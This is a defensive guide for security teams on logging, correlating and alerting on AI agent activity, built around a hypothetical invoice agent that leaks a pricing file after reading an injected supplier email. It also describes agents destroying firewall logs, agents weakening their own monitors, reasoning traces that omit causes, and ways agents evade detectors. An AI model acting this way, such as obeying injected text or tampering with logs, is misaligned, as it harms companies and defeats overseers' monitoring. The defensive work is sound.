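AWS reports that the maintainers of the two standards have begun to work together. Until they finish, a SOC can collect OpenTelemetry data from the harness, convert the main fields to OCSF for the SIEM, and keep the original records to preserve any data the conversion drops.

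### What each type of deployment can supply

How much a company can collect depends on who runs the harness and the model. Microsoft warns that the privacy defaults of AI systems, such as minimal logging and restricted retention, limit the evidence available to investigators. It advises organisations to resolve this conflict between privacy and forensic needs before an incident.

The table covers one product for each type of deployment. The first three rows are based on the vendors' documentation from 2025, and the last on NVIDIA's documentation for its guardrails toolkit. Logging defaults change, so a SOC should check what its own deployment records by sending a harmless, recognisable prompt and looking for it in the logs.

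| Deployment | What the customer can collect | What is missing by default |
|---|---|---|
| SaaS assistant (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | An audit entry for each exchange, with the user, the time and the files that the assistant used | The text of prompts and answers, which investigators have to search for with a separate tool |
| Model on a cloud platform (Amazon Bedrock) | An entry for each model call, with the account that made it | Prompts and responses, because logging of them is off |
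| Coding agent on a laptop (Claude Code) | Events for prompts, model calls and tool use, exported through OpenTelemetry | The whole export, which is off; prompt text needs a second setting |
| Self-hosted model (with NVIDIA's toolkit) | Any input, output or step that the operator's software handles | Traces, until the operator enables them and sets a destination |

With a SaaS assistant, the vendor runs both the harness and the model, so the customer gets only the fields the vendor chose to expose. Employees who use a consumer chatbot in a browser leave even less data. Kovrr notes that most browser-based use produces no standard AI telemetry, and the SOC may see only that a laptop connected to the service.

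On a cloud platform, the customer often runs the harness and the provider runs the model. If content logging is on, the platform's log shows the model's request to share a file, but the customer's harness has to record whether it carried out the request. Some platforms also store the conversation. Microsoft's *List conversation items* describes how to retrieve stored items from Azure, including tool calls, their outputs and reasoning items.

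Some companies send all their model traffic through a gateway, which gives them one place to log it. Wang, whose employer sells such gateways, points out that they cannot log tools that run locally or calls that bypass them. A gateway's log is therefore a useful addition to the harness's log but can't replace it.

Coding agents are probably the hardest to monitor because they run commands with a developer's permissions on the same machine that stores their local log. The SOC should have each event sent off that machine immediately and compare the events with the endpoint log, which doesn't depend on what the agent reported.

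Self-hosting gives the operator the most control over what to log, but if the operator logs nothing, no outside provider will have a record either.

### Keeping the logs out of the agent's reach

In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. An agent may therefore destroy evidence without intending to hide anything.

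The centre and its partner agencies therefore recommend that operators isolate agents in environments with no write access to logs. In practice, the harness should write the records and send them to a collector on another machine. The harness's credential for the collector should allow it to add records but not change or delete them. The agent's commands should run in a separate environment from the harness, since they might otherwise reach that credential.

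The harness should send one record before it runs a tool call and another when the result arrives, so that the attempt is still logged if the process crashes in between. The operator also has to decide what happens when the collector is unavailable. It makes sense to block actions that are hard to reverse, such as sharing a file outside the company. The agent could keep reading invoices and queue the records of those reads to send later.

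Timestamps should come from a clock that the agent cannot set. The harness should take its time from the company's time servers, and the collector should add the time it received each record. If the harness dates a tool call to 09:14 but the collector received the record at 11:40, the analyst knows to check whether a network fault or interference caused the delay.

The collector should send the records to storage that prevents changes for a fixed period and is managed through an administrator account that no agent can use. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it.

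A hash chain makes it possible to detect changes to records after they are written. A hash function H turns a text of any length into a short code, and nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same code. For each record rₙ, the collector computes hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁), so each code depends on the one before it. If someone alters record 118, the recomputed codes from that record onward no longer match the stored ones. An intruder with full control of the storage could recompute the whole chain, so the collector should regularly send the latest code to a system with a different administrator.

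These measures protect a record once the harness sends it, but they can't show that the record is true. If someone has tampered with the harness, false entries will still be sent securely and the chain will still verify. The only way to detect them is to check the record against an independent source. In the invoice case, that source is the receiving-system log, where the file store recorded the same share using its own clock. The agencies likewise recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

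Tool results may also contain passwords and access keys, which would make the log store attractive to attackers. The harness can replace each secret with a fingerprint before it sends the record, so that an analyst can still identify which key a run exposed.

### Reasoning traces as evidence

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or call a tool. This reasoning trace sometimes explains an action directly. The invoice agent might write that, according to the email, finance has approved releasing the pricing file, which would lead the analyst to the hidden paragraph. Writing instead that the file would settle a dispute over a bill would suggest a control incident. A trace can also reveal confusion, such as a belief that the outside address belonged to a colleague.

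The customer may not have the whole reasoning trace, because some providers return only a summary or withhold it. OpenTelemetry's conventions do not expose a model's private reasoning either, as Wang notes. The case file should therefore state whether the analyst read the full reasoning or a summary.

Even a full trace can omit what caused an action. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested this by asking models questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. These percentages don't apply to the invoice agent, because both models are now old and exam questions differ from long tasks with tools. But the results show that text can change what a model does without appearing in its reasoning.

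A trace is therefore more useful for what it mentions than for what it leaves out. If the invoice agent's trace mentions the email, the analyst has a good lead, but the email may still have been the cause even if the trace omits it. An attacker's text may also have influenced the trace, because the model had read that text before producing the trace. A trace is still better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards, because the model produced it before the action and it could have affected what the model did next.

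Specific statements are the most useful because an analyst can check them. If the trace mentions approval from finance, there should be an approval record or a message claiming that finance approved. If the agent writes that it will only read a file and then shares it, the tool call records the sharing. The agencies recommend automatic checks for discrepancies between stated intentions and observed behaviour.

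A controlled comparison gives stronger evidence of the cause. A team can run the agent many times in an isolated copy of the system, half the time with the email and half without it. If the agent shares the file in 30 of 100 runs with the email and in none of 100 without it, the email almost certainly makes a difference, whatever the trace contains. The team can make this comparison only if it has kept the original passages, memory, instructions and settings, and the provider still offers the same version of the model.

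## How are AI records joined to identity, endpoint, cloud, SaaS, API and data logs?

According to the harness's log, the invoice agent asked the file store to share a confidential file at 09:14 on 17 November. The SOC still has to find out whether the file store shared the file, which credential the request carried and whether anyone opened the file. The evidence is in other systems' logs, so the analyst has to match entries across the logs. This is reliable when the entries contain the same value, known as a key, such as a request number.

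### Keys that connect log entries

| Key | What it connects | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | One agent's actions in different systems | Several agents share an account |
| Run and trace identifiers | The steps of one run | An outside service doesn't log them |
| Session identifier | Requests within one conversation or one sign-in | Two products use "session" for different things |
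| Token identifier | A sign-in and the requests that followed from it | One token serves many runs |
| Instructing user | A run and the person who asked for it | An email or a schedule started the run |
| Target resource | A tool call and the file or mailbox it affected | The log has only a name, which someone can change |
| Time | Entries that share no identifier | Clocks differ, or many events happen at once |

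The most useful keys for joining logs are unique values that one system creates and the next copies into its own log. For example, a harness can send its call identifier with each request to the file store. If the file store logs that identifier, the analyst can match the tool call directly to the share. Many outside services don't log it. In those cases the token identifier is the best substitute, because the identity provider creates it independently of the agent.

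Vendors use session identifiers to group different things. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, uses a conversation identifier to group all the traces from one agent conversation. Microsoft's session identifier marks a user's sign-in session, which may cover several conversations. A SIEM that puts both values into one "session" field will produce false matches or no matches.

A staged test from May 2026 shows a successful join in real logs. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber had an agent send an email with the subject "Here is your invoice" to an outside address on a user's behalf. The mail log showed the agent, the user and the recipient, but the network address it recorded belonged to Microsoft. Graeber used the token identifier and a request identifier to find the matching entry in the log of Microsoft Graph, the API through which programs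 reach Microsoft's services. That entry contained the sender's real network address. The same token identifier led to the sign-in entry, which showed the agent's name and permissions.

In these logs, the agent signed in at 15:26:45 and sent the email at 15:27:05, but the main timestamp on the sign-in entry is 15:28:55. A SIEM that sorted on that field would place the sign-in after the email, so it should sort by the time of the event instead. A company can't set a vendor's clock, but it can measure how far that clock differs from its own by sharing a harmless test file and comparing the two logs.

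In an earlier post in the same series, Graeber had to match entries from an audit log and an API log that had no identifier in common. An agent had added a new secret to a blueprint, the template from which Microsoft's system creates agents, and Graeber matched two entries by agent, type of action and time. Their timestamps are 59 seconds apart, and the target is a production blueprint in the audit entry but a development blueprint in the API entry. Either the example contains a mistake or the entries record two separate requests. Graeber warns that this kind of inference is always prone to error. An analyst who has to rely on it should at least compare the targets as well.

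The same audit entry labelled the agent "notAgentic". Microsoft's documentation tells administrators to treat any other value in that field as a sign of an agent, so a detection rule that followed it would have missed the action. Another Microsoft page says that audit logs do not distinguish agents by default, and recommends looking up the identifiers or joining the sign-in logs. The product was still in preview when Graeber tested it, so the field may work now. A SOC can check by having one of its own agents make a harmless change and reading that field in the audit entry.

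### Did the person act, or the agent?

Suppose that three agents and a nightly backup script all use the account svc-invoice. If the file store records that svc-invoice shared file 2207, the entry doesn't show which of the four did it. The company can fix this by giving each agent its own account and each run a new, short-lived token, so that a token identifier points to a single run. If an old system accepts only one account, the company can send all requests through a gateway that logs which agent made each one.

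A different confusion arises when an agent acts with a user's own sign-in token. If a clerk asks an agent to check a bill and the agent shares a file, the file store's log entry looks the same as if the clerk had shared it. The clerk may be blamed for something the agent did, or may leak a file deliberately and blame the agent. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) lists this among the risks of agents as a "loss of non-repudiation", meaning that nobody can prove who performed an action.

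A delegation record can restore the distinction. OAuth is a widely used framework in which a program receives a token that gives it limited access to another service. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard from 2020, define two ways for a program to act for a user. With impersonation, the program appears to be the user. With delegation, the token identifies both:

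```
{
  "sub": "clerk@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The outer `sub` (subject) is the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` (actor) is the agent. If the agent passes the work to a second agent, the second becomes the actor and the first moves to a nested `act` inside it, which preserves the chain. The receiving system has to copy both the subject and the actor into its log, or the log won't distinguish the agent's actions from the person's.

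Support for this is incomplete. The 2020 standard defines the actor field for one way of obtaining tokens, but other common methods have no agreed place for it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common structure, with a further field that can mark the actor as an AI agent. The draft also warns against treating the OAuth client identifier as the actor, because it identifies a registered application, under which several agents may run. Another draft, the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, would have let users approve a specific agent during sign-in, but it has expired. For older systems that accept only impersonation, Arcjet's *AI Agent Identity and On-Behalf-Of Authorization* recommends short-lived tokens and a record at the service that issues them. An analyst could then use that record to trace a token to its agent.

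Delegation proves that the agent had a user's authority, but not that the user asked for the action. In Graeber's email test, the user consented about 20 minutes before the agent sent the email, and the consent entry contains nothing about an email. The analyst therefore needs the request from the harness's log. The instruction may also have come from someone else, such as a clerk using an agent that runs under a finance manager's authority.

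SC Media suggests testing whether these records are good enough by picking any agent credential in active use and seeing whether the SOC can trace it to a person within two minutes. Investigators who don't trace the credential may restrict the wrong identity. The invoice agent starts when an email arrives, so investigators would trace it to the accounts payable employee who set up that trigger, though no employee instructed the individual run.

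### The invoice case in ten log entries

In the hypothetical case, the harness runs on a rented server called inv-02. It fetches the account's key from a cloud vault and exchanges the key for a token valid for one run. The times are in UTC, corrected for differences between clocks.

| Row | Time | Source | Event | Keys in the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:13:20 | SaaS (mail service) | A supplier's email arrives in the accounts payable mailbox | Email 30418 |
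| 2 | 09:13:31 | Endpoint (inv-02) | The harness starts a process for the run | Server inv-02, run 5521 |
| 3 | 09:13:32 | Cloud (key vault) | The vault releases a key to the server | Server inv-02, key 4c1f |
| 4 | 09:13:33 | Identity provider | svc-invoice exchanges the key for a token | Key 4c1f, token t-63a9 |
| 5 | 09:13:41 | AI record, step 2 | The agent reads the email | Run 5521, email 30418 |
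| 6 | 09:14:02 | Data (file access log) | svc-invoice runs a search that returns the pricing file | Token t-63a9, file 2207 |
| 7 | 09:14:07.4 | AI record, step 9 | The agent asks to share the file with r.holm@billing-help.example | Run 5521, call-7f21, file 2207 |
| 8 | 09:14:07.6 | API (file store gateway) | A sharing request from inv-02 succeeds | Token t-63a9, call-7f21, request 90377 |
| 9 | 09:14:07.8 | SaaS (file store) | The file store creates a sharing link for the same recipient | Request 90377, file 2207, link 88412 |
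| 10 | 09:26:40 | Data (file access log) | Someone at an outside address downloads the file through the link | Link 88412, file 2207 |

The alert in row 9 can be traced through the other logs without guessing from timestamps. Its request number leads to row 8, which contains a token identifier and a call identifier. The token identifier leads to the sign-in in row 4, and from there the key and the server lead to rows 3 and 2. The call identifier leads to row 7, and the run number then leads to row 5, where the agent read the email. The link number connects the share with the download 12 minutes later.

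The SIEM can follow the same path automatically:

```
share   = the file store entry that raised the alert
request = API entry with the same request number as share
token   = identity entry with the same token identifier as request
call    = AI record with the same call identifier as request

if request or token is missing:
    result = "unresolved: find the missing log"

else if call is missing:
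    if the AI records have no gap around request.time:
        result = "share made outside the harness: possible stolen credential"
    else:
        result = "unresolved: AI records incomplete"

else if call.file or call.recipient differs from share:
    result = "records conflict: possible fault or tampering"

else if request.address is not the harness server's address:
    result = "possible stolen token"

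else:
    result = "the agent made the share"

add the earlier steps of call.run, with the text the agent read
add endpoint entries for call.run and cloud entries for token.key
add every download through share.link
sort all entries by the time of the event
label each match "exact" (same identifier) or "inferred" (time, account, target)
```

The check for gaps matters most because a share with no matching tool call suggests a stolen credential only if the AI records are complete for that period. The analyst can judge this from the records' sequence numbers. Comparing addresses catches a stolen token only if the thief uses it from another machine. If the analyst concludes that the agent made the share, they still have to establish the cause.

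### What the SOC loses with each missing source

| Missing source | Conclusion the analyst can no longer draw |
|---|---|
| AI records (rows 5 and 7) | That the agent made the request, and that it had read the email beforehand |
| Identity (row 4) | Which key produced the token, and so which key to revoke |
| Endpoint (row 2) | Which program was running on inv-02, apart from what the harness itself reports |
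| Cloud (row 3) | Whether another machine also fetched the key |
| SaaS (rows 1 and 9) | Which other mailboxes received the email, and which recipient the file store actually let in |
| API (row 8) | Which token and which tool call produced the link |
| Data (rows 6 and 10) | Whether anyone downloaded the file |

An analyst can make up for some of these losses more easily than others. If the API log is missing, rows 7 and 9 still match on the agent's account, the file and the recipient, and their times are less than half a second apart. The analyst can infer that the rows are linked. That inference is strong when there is little other activity, but weaker if the agent shares the same file with the same recipient several times. Nothing else in the timeline can replace row 10. Without it, the company would know that it had exposed its prices, but not whether anyone had seen them.

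A SOC can run this exercise on paper for each of its important agents. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, recommends a reference card that links a business function to an investigation question, a log source and a ready-made query. For the invoice agent, one line might link supplier payments to the question "Did an outsider open the file?", the file access log and a search by link number. Saul leads a team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with incidents. The team has found that the accounts, keys and tokens created for AI systems are often missing from the inventories that responders use, so a good query may still miss an agent nobody listed.

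### Whether to trust the agent's records or the receiving system's

Security practitioners disagree about which of these layers deserves priority. Gadi Evron, who led the Cloud Security Alliance's work on the Hugging Face post-mortem, wants controls inside agents to monitor their actions and decisions. He warns against relying on external telemetry or sandboxing, arguing that agents find a way around outside barriers. Mitiga's chief operating officer, writing in TechRadar, would start with the logs of the systems on which agents act, which are independent evidence because the agent doesn't write them. Both have a commercial interest. Evron runs Knostic, which sells security for AI systems, and Mitiga sells threat detection for cloud and SaaS services.

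Mitiga's executive also faults the monitoring list in the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance asks organisations to monitor the model, harness, host and network. The list omits identity, OAuth grants (the permissions that users give to applications), service accounts and API tokens. Elsewhere, the guidance calls for least-privilege access and for revoking credentials that an agent has accessed. But revocation comes after someone has noticed the problem, so the criticism stands.

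A company can inspect little of what happens inside a vendor-hosted agent. If the invoice agent ran on a vendor's servers, the vendor would hold the records in rows 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the company would see only the fields the vendor chose to expose. The company's own logs could still show that the agent's account shared the file and that someone downloaded it. Those logs would be enough for the company to remove the link and revoke the token, which supports Mitiga's position. The company would need the vendor's records to explain why the agent shared the file.

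Evron's argument is much stronger for an in-house agent. The harness has the email's text and receives the proposed share before the file store does, so a control in the harness can stop the action, whereas the file store logs a share only after it happens. However, a monitor inside the harness may have no access to the model's reasoning, and it can fail together with the harness. Mitiga's executive notes that agents have weakened their own monitors.

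OpenAI's experience in July also counts against relying only on direct monitoring of AI agents. OpenAI could monitor its own agents directly, yet the alert of 19 July concerned identity-related API calls. This is one case, and better monitoring of the agents might have raised an alert weeks earlier. Still, it suggests that identity belongs in the guidance's list, even for the laboratories it is mainly aimed at.

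When the agent belongs to an outside intruder, the victim has no harness to instrument, and few victims will recover the agents' own logs as Hugging Face did. Evron's advice would have helped OpenAI, and through it Hugging Face, but it gives victims nothing to install themselves. Elastic, which sells security software, has matched each stage of the Hugging Face intrusion to endpoint and SIEM rules that its customers can already switch on. It did so after the details were public, so the comparison shows that familiar kinds of log recorded the activity, but not that a team would have reacted in time.

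The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because the receiving system's log is better evidence of what happened to the file, while the agent's records are better evidence of why. If the harness records a successful share but the file store has no such link, the analyst should treat the share as unproven and look for a fault or tampering. Even the post-mortem that Evron edited recommends correlating both kinds of evidence. Participants in NIST's May workshop recommended both telemetry from a model's reasoning and stronger governance of non-human identities, according to ExecutiveGov. A company that can make only one improvement this year should probably start with the receiving systems, since their logs help in all three situations. If it has an in-house agent that can move money or share files, it should add the agent's records soon afterwards.

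### Why agent events belong in the existing SIEM

Vendors sell separate consoles for monitoring AI agents, but SC Media argues against running one alongside the SIEM, calling it "a second console nobody watches". The SIEM already holds the identity and endpoint records that analysts need to compare with an agent's actions, and the SOC's staffing and procedures are built around it. In the invoice case, a separate AI console would show only rows 5 and 7, and the analyst would have to copy identifiers by hand to find the other eight. Analysts could also miss alerts in a second queue.

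A tool built for AI agents still has advantages. SC Media concedes that ordinary SIEM rules respond to volume, speed and known attack patterns, and do not recognise an agent that has drifted from its task. A specialised tool can show a long run in order, with the full text of each input, and can use a second model to compare an action with the task. It can also combine the histories of agents that work together. Some tools can block a tool call before it runs. According to the law firm Reed Smith, US and allied agencies recommend merging individual agents' logs into one human-readable log for the whole system.

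Cost is another reason to keep the full text out of the SIEM, since many SIEM products charge by data volume. If a company's agents make 5,000 runs a day, with 40 steps per run and 20 kilobytes of text per step, the full text comes to 4 gigabytes a day. A one-kilobyte summary of each step would total 200 megabytes a day.

A company should keep full trajectories in the specialised tool and send the SIEM a short event for each tool call. The event should contain the agent, the instructing user, the run, call and token identifiers, the target, the result and a reference to the full record. The tool's alerts should go into the SOC's normal queue. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to study how logging should change for AI and may update its log-management guide. Until then, a company can follow SC Media's advice and require SIEM export when choosing an agent platform. To test whether the records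 join, it can have the agent share a harmless file and check whether an analyst can trace the file store's entry to the tool call using identifiers alone.

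## Which AI events should raise an alert, and how urgent are they?

A company whose agents make 5,000 runs a day, of 40 steps each, may send its SIEM up to 200,000 tool calls a day, almost all of them ordinary work. The SOC needs detection rules that pick out the few an analyst should see. It also has to decide which alerts can wait in a queue and which should page the person on call.

A rule can check whether activity matches known attack techniques, exceeds an agent's permitted scope, departs from the agent's own history, or touches decoys that nobody should use. Some companies also run classifiers that search incoming text for hidden instructions.

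### Known attack behaviour on hosts and in clouds

Some actions are suspicious whether a person or an AI agent performs them. A program that converts uploaded datasets has no reason to open a command shell, so the SIEM can raise an alert whenever a data-processing service starts a shell or a download tool. The rule works even if the SOC doesn't know that an AI agent is involved, which makes it useful against an outsider's agent.

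Elastic matched rules of this kind to the stages of the Hugging Face intrusion. Some of them check the audit log of Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage server clusters.

| Stage of the intrusion | Activity that the rules look for | Log source |
|---|---|---|
| Running code on a dataset server | A worker process starts a shell, downloads a program or runs encoded code | Endpoint |
| Collecting credentials | A process searches files or settings for passwords and cloud keys | Endpoint |
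| Using credentials in clusters | An account lists secrets, creates tokens or checks its own permissions from an unusual program | Kubernetes audit log |
| Using credentials in the cloud | A key appears from a new address, or a token from several | AWS audit log |
| Communicating with outside servers | A newly created program contacts a file-sharing service | Endpoint, including name lookups |

Coding agents routinely open shells and install packages, which can trigger such rules. Elastic advises exempting only specific noisy actions on specific machines. Alerts on credential access, unusual connections and attempts to keep access to a machine should remain on even for an approved agent, because an agent that follows injected instructions still runs as the approved program.

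### Would these rules have caught the attack in time?

Elastic's mapping shows that the behaviour in the public accounts fits existing rules. To stop the attack, Hugging Face would also have needed the right logs from the affected servers, few enough false alarms for the real alert to stand out, and a severity high enough to page someone at the weekend. Hugging Face's own tools raised alerts, but those paged nobody. Elastic's rules might have done no better, since Elastic gives no false-alarm counts for them.

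Elastic also replayed the intrusion through Attack Discovery, its tool that uses language models to group related alerts. Elastic built the replay from public reporting and mock data, so it can't show how well the tool would have separated the attack from Hugging Face's real traffic. Elastic says it does not claim complete coverage, particularly against agents built to evade its rules.

A better test would run the rules over Hugging Face's recorded logs in their original order to see when they would first have paged someone, then over several ordinary weeks from the same servers to count false pages. An alert early on Saturday evening could have helped keep the agents from gaining administrator rights on several clusters. An alert on Monday would have been too late for that, but a mapping of rules to stages would count both as detection.

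### Actions outside an agent's permitted scope

The invoice agent used no attack technique when it leaked the pricing file, because sharing documents is part of its job. To recognise the leak, the SOC needs a statement of what the agent may do. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA asks operators to define security boundaries and a scope of actions for each agent.

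If the accounts payable team states that the agent may share documents only with registered suppliers, a simple rule can raise an alert whenever the agent's account shares a file with an outside address that is not in the supplier register. The file store's log would have triggered this alert at 09:14. False alarms from this rule usually mean that the written scope or the register is out of date.

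The rule misses harm within the permitted scope, such as sending a registered supplier a competitor's prices. Scope is also hard to define for a coding agent told to "fix this failing test", because the task could require almost any command. For such agents, the SOC can start with a short list of actions that no task should need, such as changing log settings. Elastic has two rules of this type. One detects an unusual process editing an AI tool's configuration, and the other detects a coding tool started with its permission checks off.

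### Departures from an agent's normal pattern

The SIEM can also compare an agent's activity with a baseline of its past activity. A SOC could raise an alert when the invoice agent opens three times as many files in an hour as in its busiest hour of the past 30 days. In TechRadar, Mitiga's executive recommends building a baseline for each agent identity from the logs of the systems the agent acts on. If the agent shared an account with a nightly backup, the backup's thousands of file reads would inflate the baseline and hide the surge.

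Security teams can compare more than volume. In *When the Playbook Breaks*, Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) suggest looking for unusual sequences of tool calls, spikes in document searches, and a burst of guardrail refusals followed by a request that succeeds. They consider the last pattern a classic sign of a jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its safety limits.

Baselines also shift for harmless reasons. A new model version may search more often than the old one, and the end of a quarter brings more invoices. The SOC should therefore show the model version and recent configuration changes beside each baseline alert. A new agent has no history, so the SOC has to rely on the other rules for its first weeks.

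A volume rule would have missed the invoice leak, which involved only one search and one share. A rule that flags first-time recipients would have caught it, but would also fire for every new supplier. That rule is useful as a supporting signal, but it would raise too many false alarms to justify waking an analyst on its own.

### Decoys

The SOC can leave a canary credential, which is a decoy password or key, in a configuration file and page the on-call responder whenever a sign-in attempt uses it. The Vanguard USA reports that the October guidance suggests canaries for detecting agents that have gained access outside their intended bounds.

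False alarms should be rare, especially if the rule alerts on use of the key rather than on reads of the file that contains it. Backups, search indexers and agents looking for something else may read that file. The SOC should also know whether it runs any security scanner that tests the credentials it finds.

An untouched decoy key is only weak evidence that an agent is behaving. The invoice agent leaked the file with its own valid credentials, so it had no need to try another key. A decoy document would cover more cases. For example, a fake price list could raise an alert if any account shares it outside the company.

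### Classifiers that look for hidden instructions

An injection classifier is usually a small model that scores each piece of text before the agent reads it. A score above a chosen threshold triggers an alert or blocks the text. In the invoice case, a classifier could have flagged the supplier's email before the agent searched for any file.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) evaluated fifteen such detectors on the text that agents' tools return. Liu ran the correct tool calls from two simulated workplaces, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a language model, so the outputs were certain to be harmless. Liu then inserted known attacks into these outputs. At their default settings, the detectors had false-alarm rates from zero to 93%. One popular detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, which would have interrupted 69% of the tasks because a task usually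 involves several outputs. Another, PIGuard, gave its highest score to a message confirming a password change.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. The next table gives the share of attacks that each of four detectors caught when Liu set it to flag 1% of harmless texts. BIPIA is an older benchmark of emails, tables and code with inserted attacks.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
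|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82% | 100% | 38% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (Meta) | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| Prismor | 72% | 15% | 4% |
| PIGuard | 2% | 53% | 95% |

A buyer who looked only at BIPIA would choose PIGuard, which missed almost every attack in AgentDojo. Training data explains much of this discrepancy. PIGuard's developers trained it on more than 1,100 full BIPIA inputs. Horizon-Labs was trained on text resembling agents' tool outputs, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks.

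Other evaluations find that a classifier's performance depends heavily on the test. In *WebAgentGuard* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 caught only 2% of attacks that used pop-ups on web pages. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on a collection of 18 datasets. When the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, one classifier ranked a random attack above a random harmless text 99.6% of the time. That fell to 91.2% on datasets it had not seen.

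Liu's detection rates are upper bounds, because the attacks were fixed and a real attacker can reword a message until it passes. The tests also left out closed commercial detectors. The false-alarm rates do not depend on the attacker, and a company can measure them by running a week of its agent's ordinary tool outputs through a candidate detector. The company should copy the exact input format, because one detector's false-alarm rate on τ-bench fell from 86% to 4% when Liu labelled the text as a tool result.

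Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, a classifier that screens 200,000 harmless texts a day would produce about 2,000 false alerts daily. Its output should therefore be used to support other evidence and should rarely trigger a page by itself.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

The same problem affects any rule that looks for rare harm in a large volume of activity. *One Prompt, Ten Commands* (Trent, 2026) reports research by the identity security company BeyondTrust on coding agents on customers' machines. In four weeks, the agents requested about 1.28 million shell commands in response to roughly 132,000 prompts, or nearly ten per prompt, though some of the commands may never have run. BeyondTrust released the research alongside a product for controlling AI agents (Lagonsin, 2026, *BeyondTrust launches AI agent security with new research*).

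Suppose that five of those commands were harmful. BeyondTrust's figures don't establish how many were, so the five is an assumption. Suppose also that a rule catches 90% of harmful commands and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

```
true alerts  = 5 × 0.90             = 4.5
false alerts = 1,279,995 × 0.001    ≈ 1,280
precision    = 4.5 / (4.5 + 1,280)  ≈ 0.35%
```

Precision is the share of alerts that are real. The rule correctly ignores 99.9% of harmless commands, but analysts would still open about 285 alerts for each harmful command they found. A smaller company would have fewer alerts, but the same precision if the same proportion of its commands were harmful. For half of the alerts to be real, the rule could wrongly flag only about one in 284,000 harmless commands.

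The assumed false-alarm rate of 0.1% is at the low end of measured rates. On a set of harmless prompts, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) found rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. The comparison is rough because those filters screen prompts, not shell commands. At a rate of 1%, the rule in the example would produce 12,800 false alerts and have a precision of about 0.035%.

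### What happens when signals are combined

Suppose the first rule fires when a command reads a credentials file. A second signal is whether the same machine then contacts an address for the first time. Assume such contact follows 80% of the harmful commands and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Condition for an alert | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 4.5 | 1,280 | 0.35% |
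| Either signal | 4.9 | About 14,070 | 0.035% |
| Both signals, if independent | 3.6 | 12.8 | 22% |
| Both signals, if the second also follows 30% of the first one's false alarms | 3.6 | 384 | 0.9% |

Requiring both signals raises precision from 0.35% to 22%, but it also raises the average number of harmful commands missed from 0.5 to 1.4 out of five. An analyst could reasonably investigate 16 alerts in four weeks.

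Most of that improvement disappears if the same harmless activity triggers the signals. For example, a developer setting up a new cloud service will have an agent read a credentials file and then contact a new address. The SOC should therefore combine signals that have different innocent explanations, such as a classifier flagging an email and the file store recording an unregistered recipient. It can measure the overlap in its own logs by counting how often the second signal follows a known false alarm from the first.

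The SOC can still record every weak signal without showing each one to an analyst. For example, an Elastic rule marks any endpoint alert from an AI tool or from a program that the tool started. This lets the SIEM group the alerts from one agent, but a marked alert is no more likely to be real.

### Scoring severity before the damage is known

NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses. But they list severity scores as future work, so SOCs have to write their own scale for now.

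Meghnagi and colleagues recommend scoring what an AI system could reach as well as what it has done. They also describe an OWASP scheme that rates impact from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) in five categories: the AI system's performance, data, availability, reputation and finance, and repair effort. The highest rating becomes the incident's severity. This suits an incident whose effects the team already understands, but an analyst who received the alert three minutes ago may not know any of them.

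An analyst could score the following columns from the first alert, provided that someone has recorded the agent's permissions in advance.

| Score | Authority: what the agent can do | Reach: where it can do it | Damage seen so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read ordinary business data | One person's files or a test system | None, or a blocked attempt |
| 2 | Read confidential data or edit records | One team or application | An unauthorised change or exposure, with no known loss |
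| 3 | Share data outside, make payments or change live systems | Several teams, or an outside party | Confirmed loss of data or money |
| 4 | Manage accounts, credentials or logs | Most of the company, or other companies' systems | Widespread loss or loss of control over key systems |

The potential harm is the lower of the authority and reach scores, because serious harm requires both. An agent with full control of one isolated test machine scores 4 for authority and 1 for reach, so its potential is 1. The severity is then the higher of the potential and the damage:

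```
severity = max(damage, min(authority, reach))
```

The invoice agent can share confidential files with outside parties, so it scores 3 for authority and 3 for reach. When the file store created the link at 09:14, nobody had downloaded the file and the damage score was 2. A scale based only on damage would have raised the case to 3 at 09:26, after the download. Including authority and reach makes the case a 3 at 09:14, which gives a responder about 12 minutes to remove the link before the file is downloaded.

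The scores should cover any credentials the agent has obtained, as well as its own. At Hugging Face, one stolen credential gave the agents administrator rights on several clusters, which would have immediately raised the authority score to 4.

### When to page someone

Severity doesn't measure how likely an alert is to be real. If every alert about a powerful agent paged someone, the false alarms in the BeyondTrust example would all go to the on-call staff. The paging rule should combine severity with the strength of the evidence:

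| Severity | Strong evidence, such as use of a decoy or a confirmed breach of scope | Weak signals only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Page at once | Page when two different rules match within 72 hours |
| 3 | Page at once | Page when three different rules match within 72 hours |
| 2 | Review the same day | Review the next working day when three rules match |
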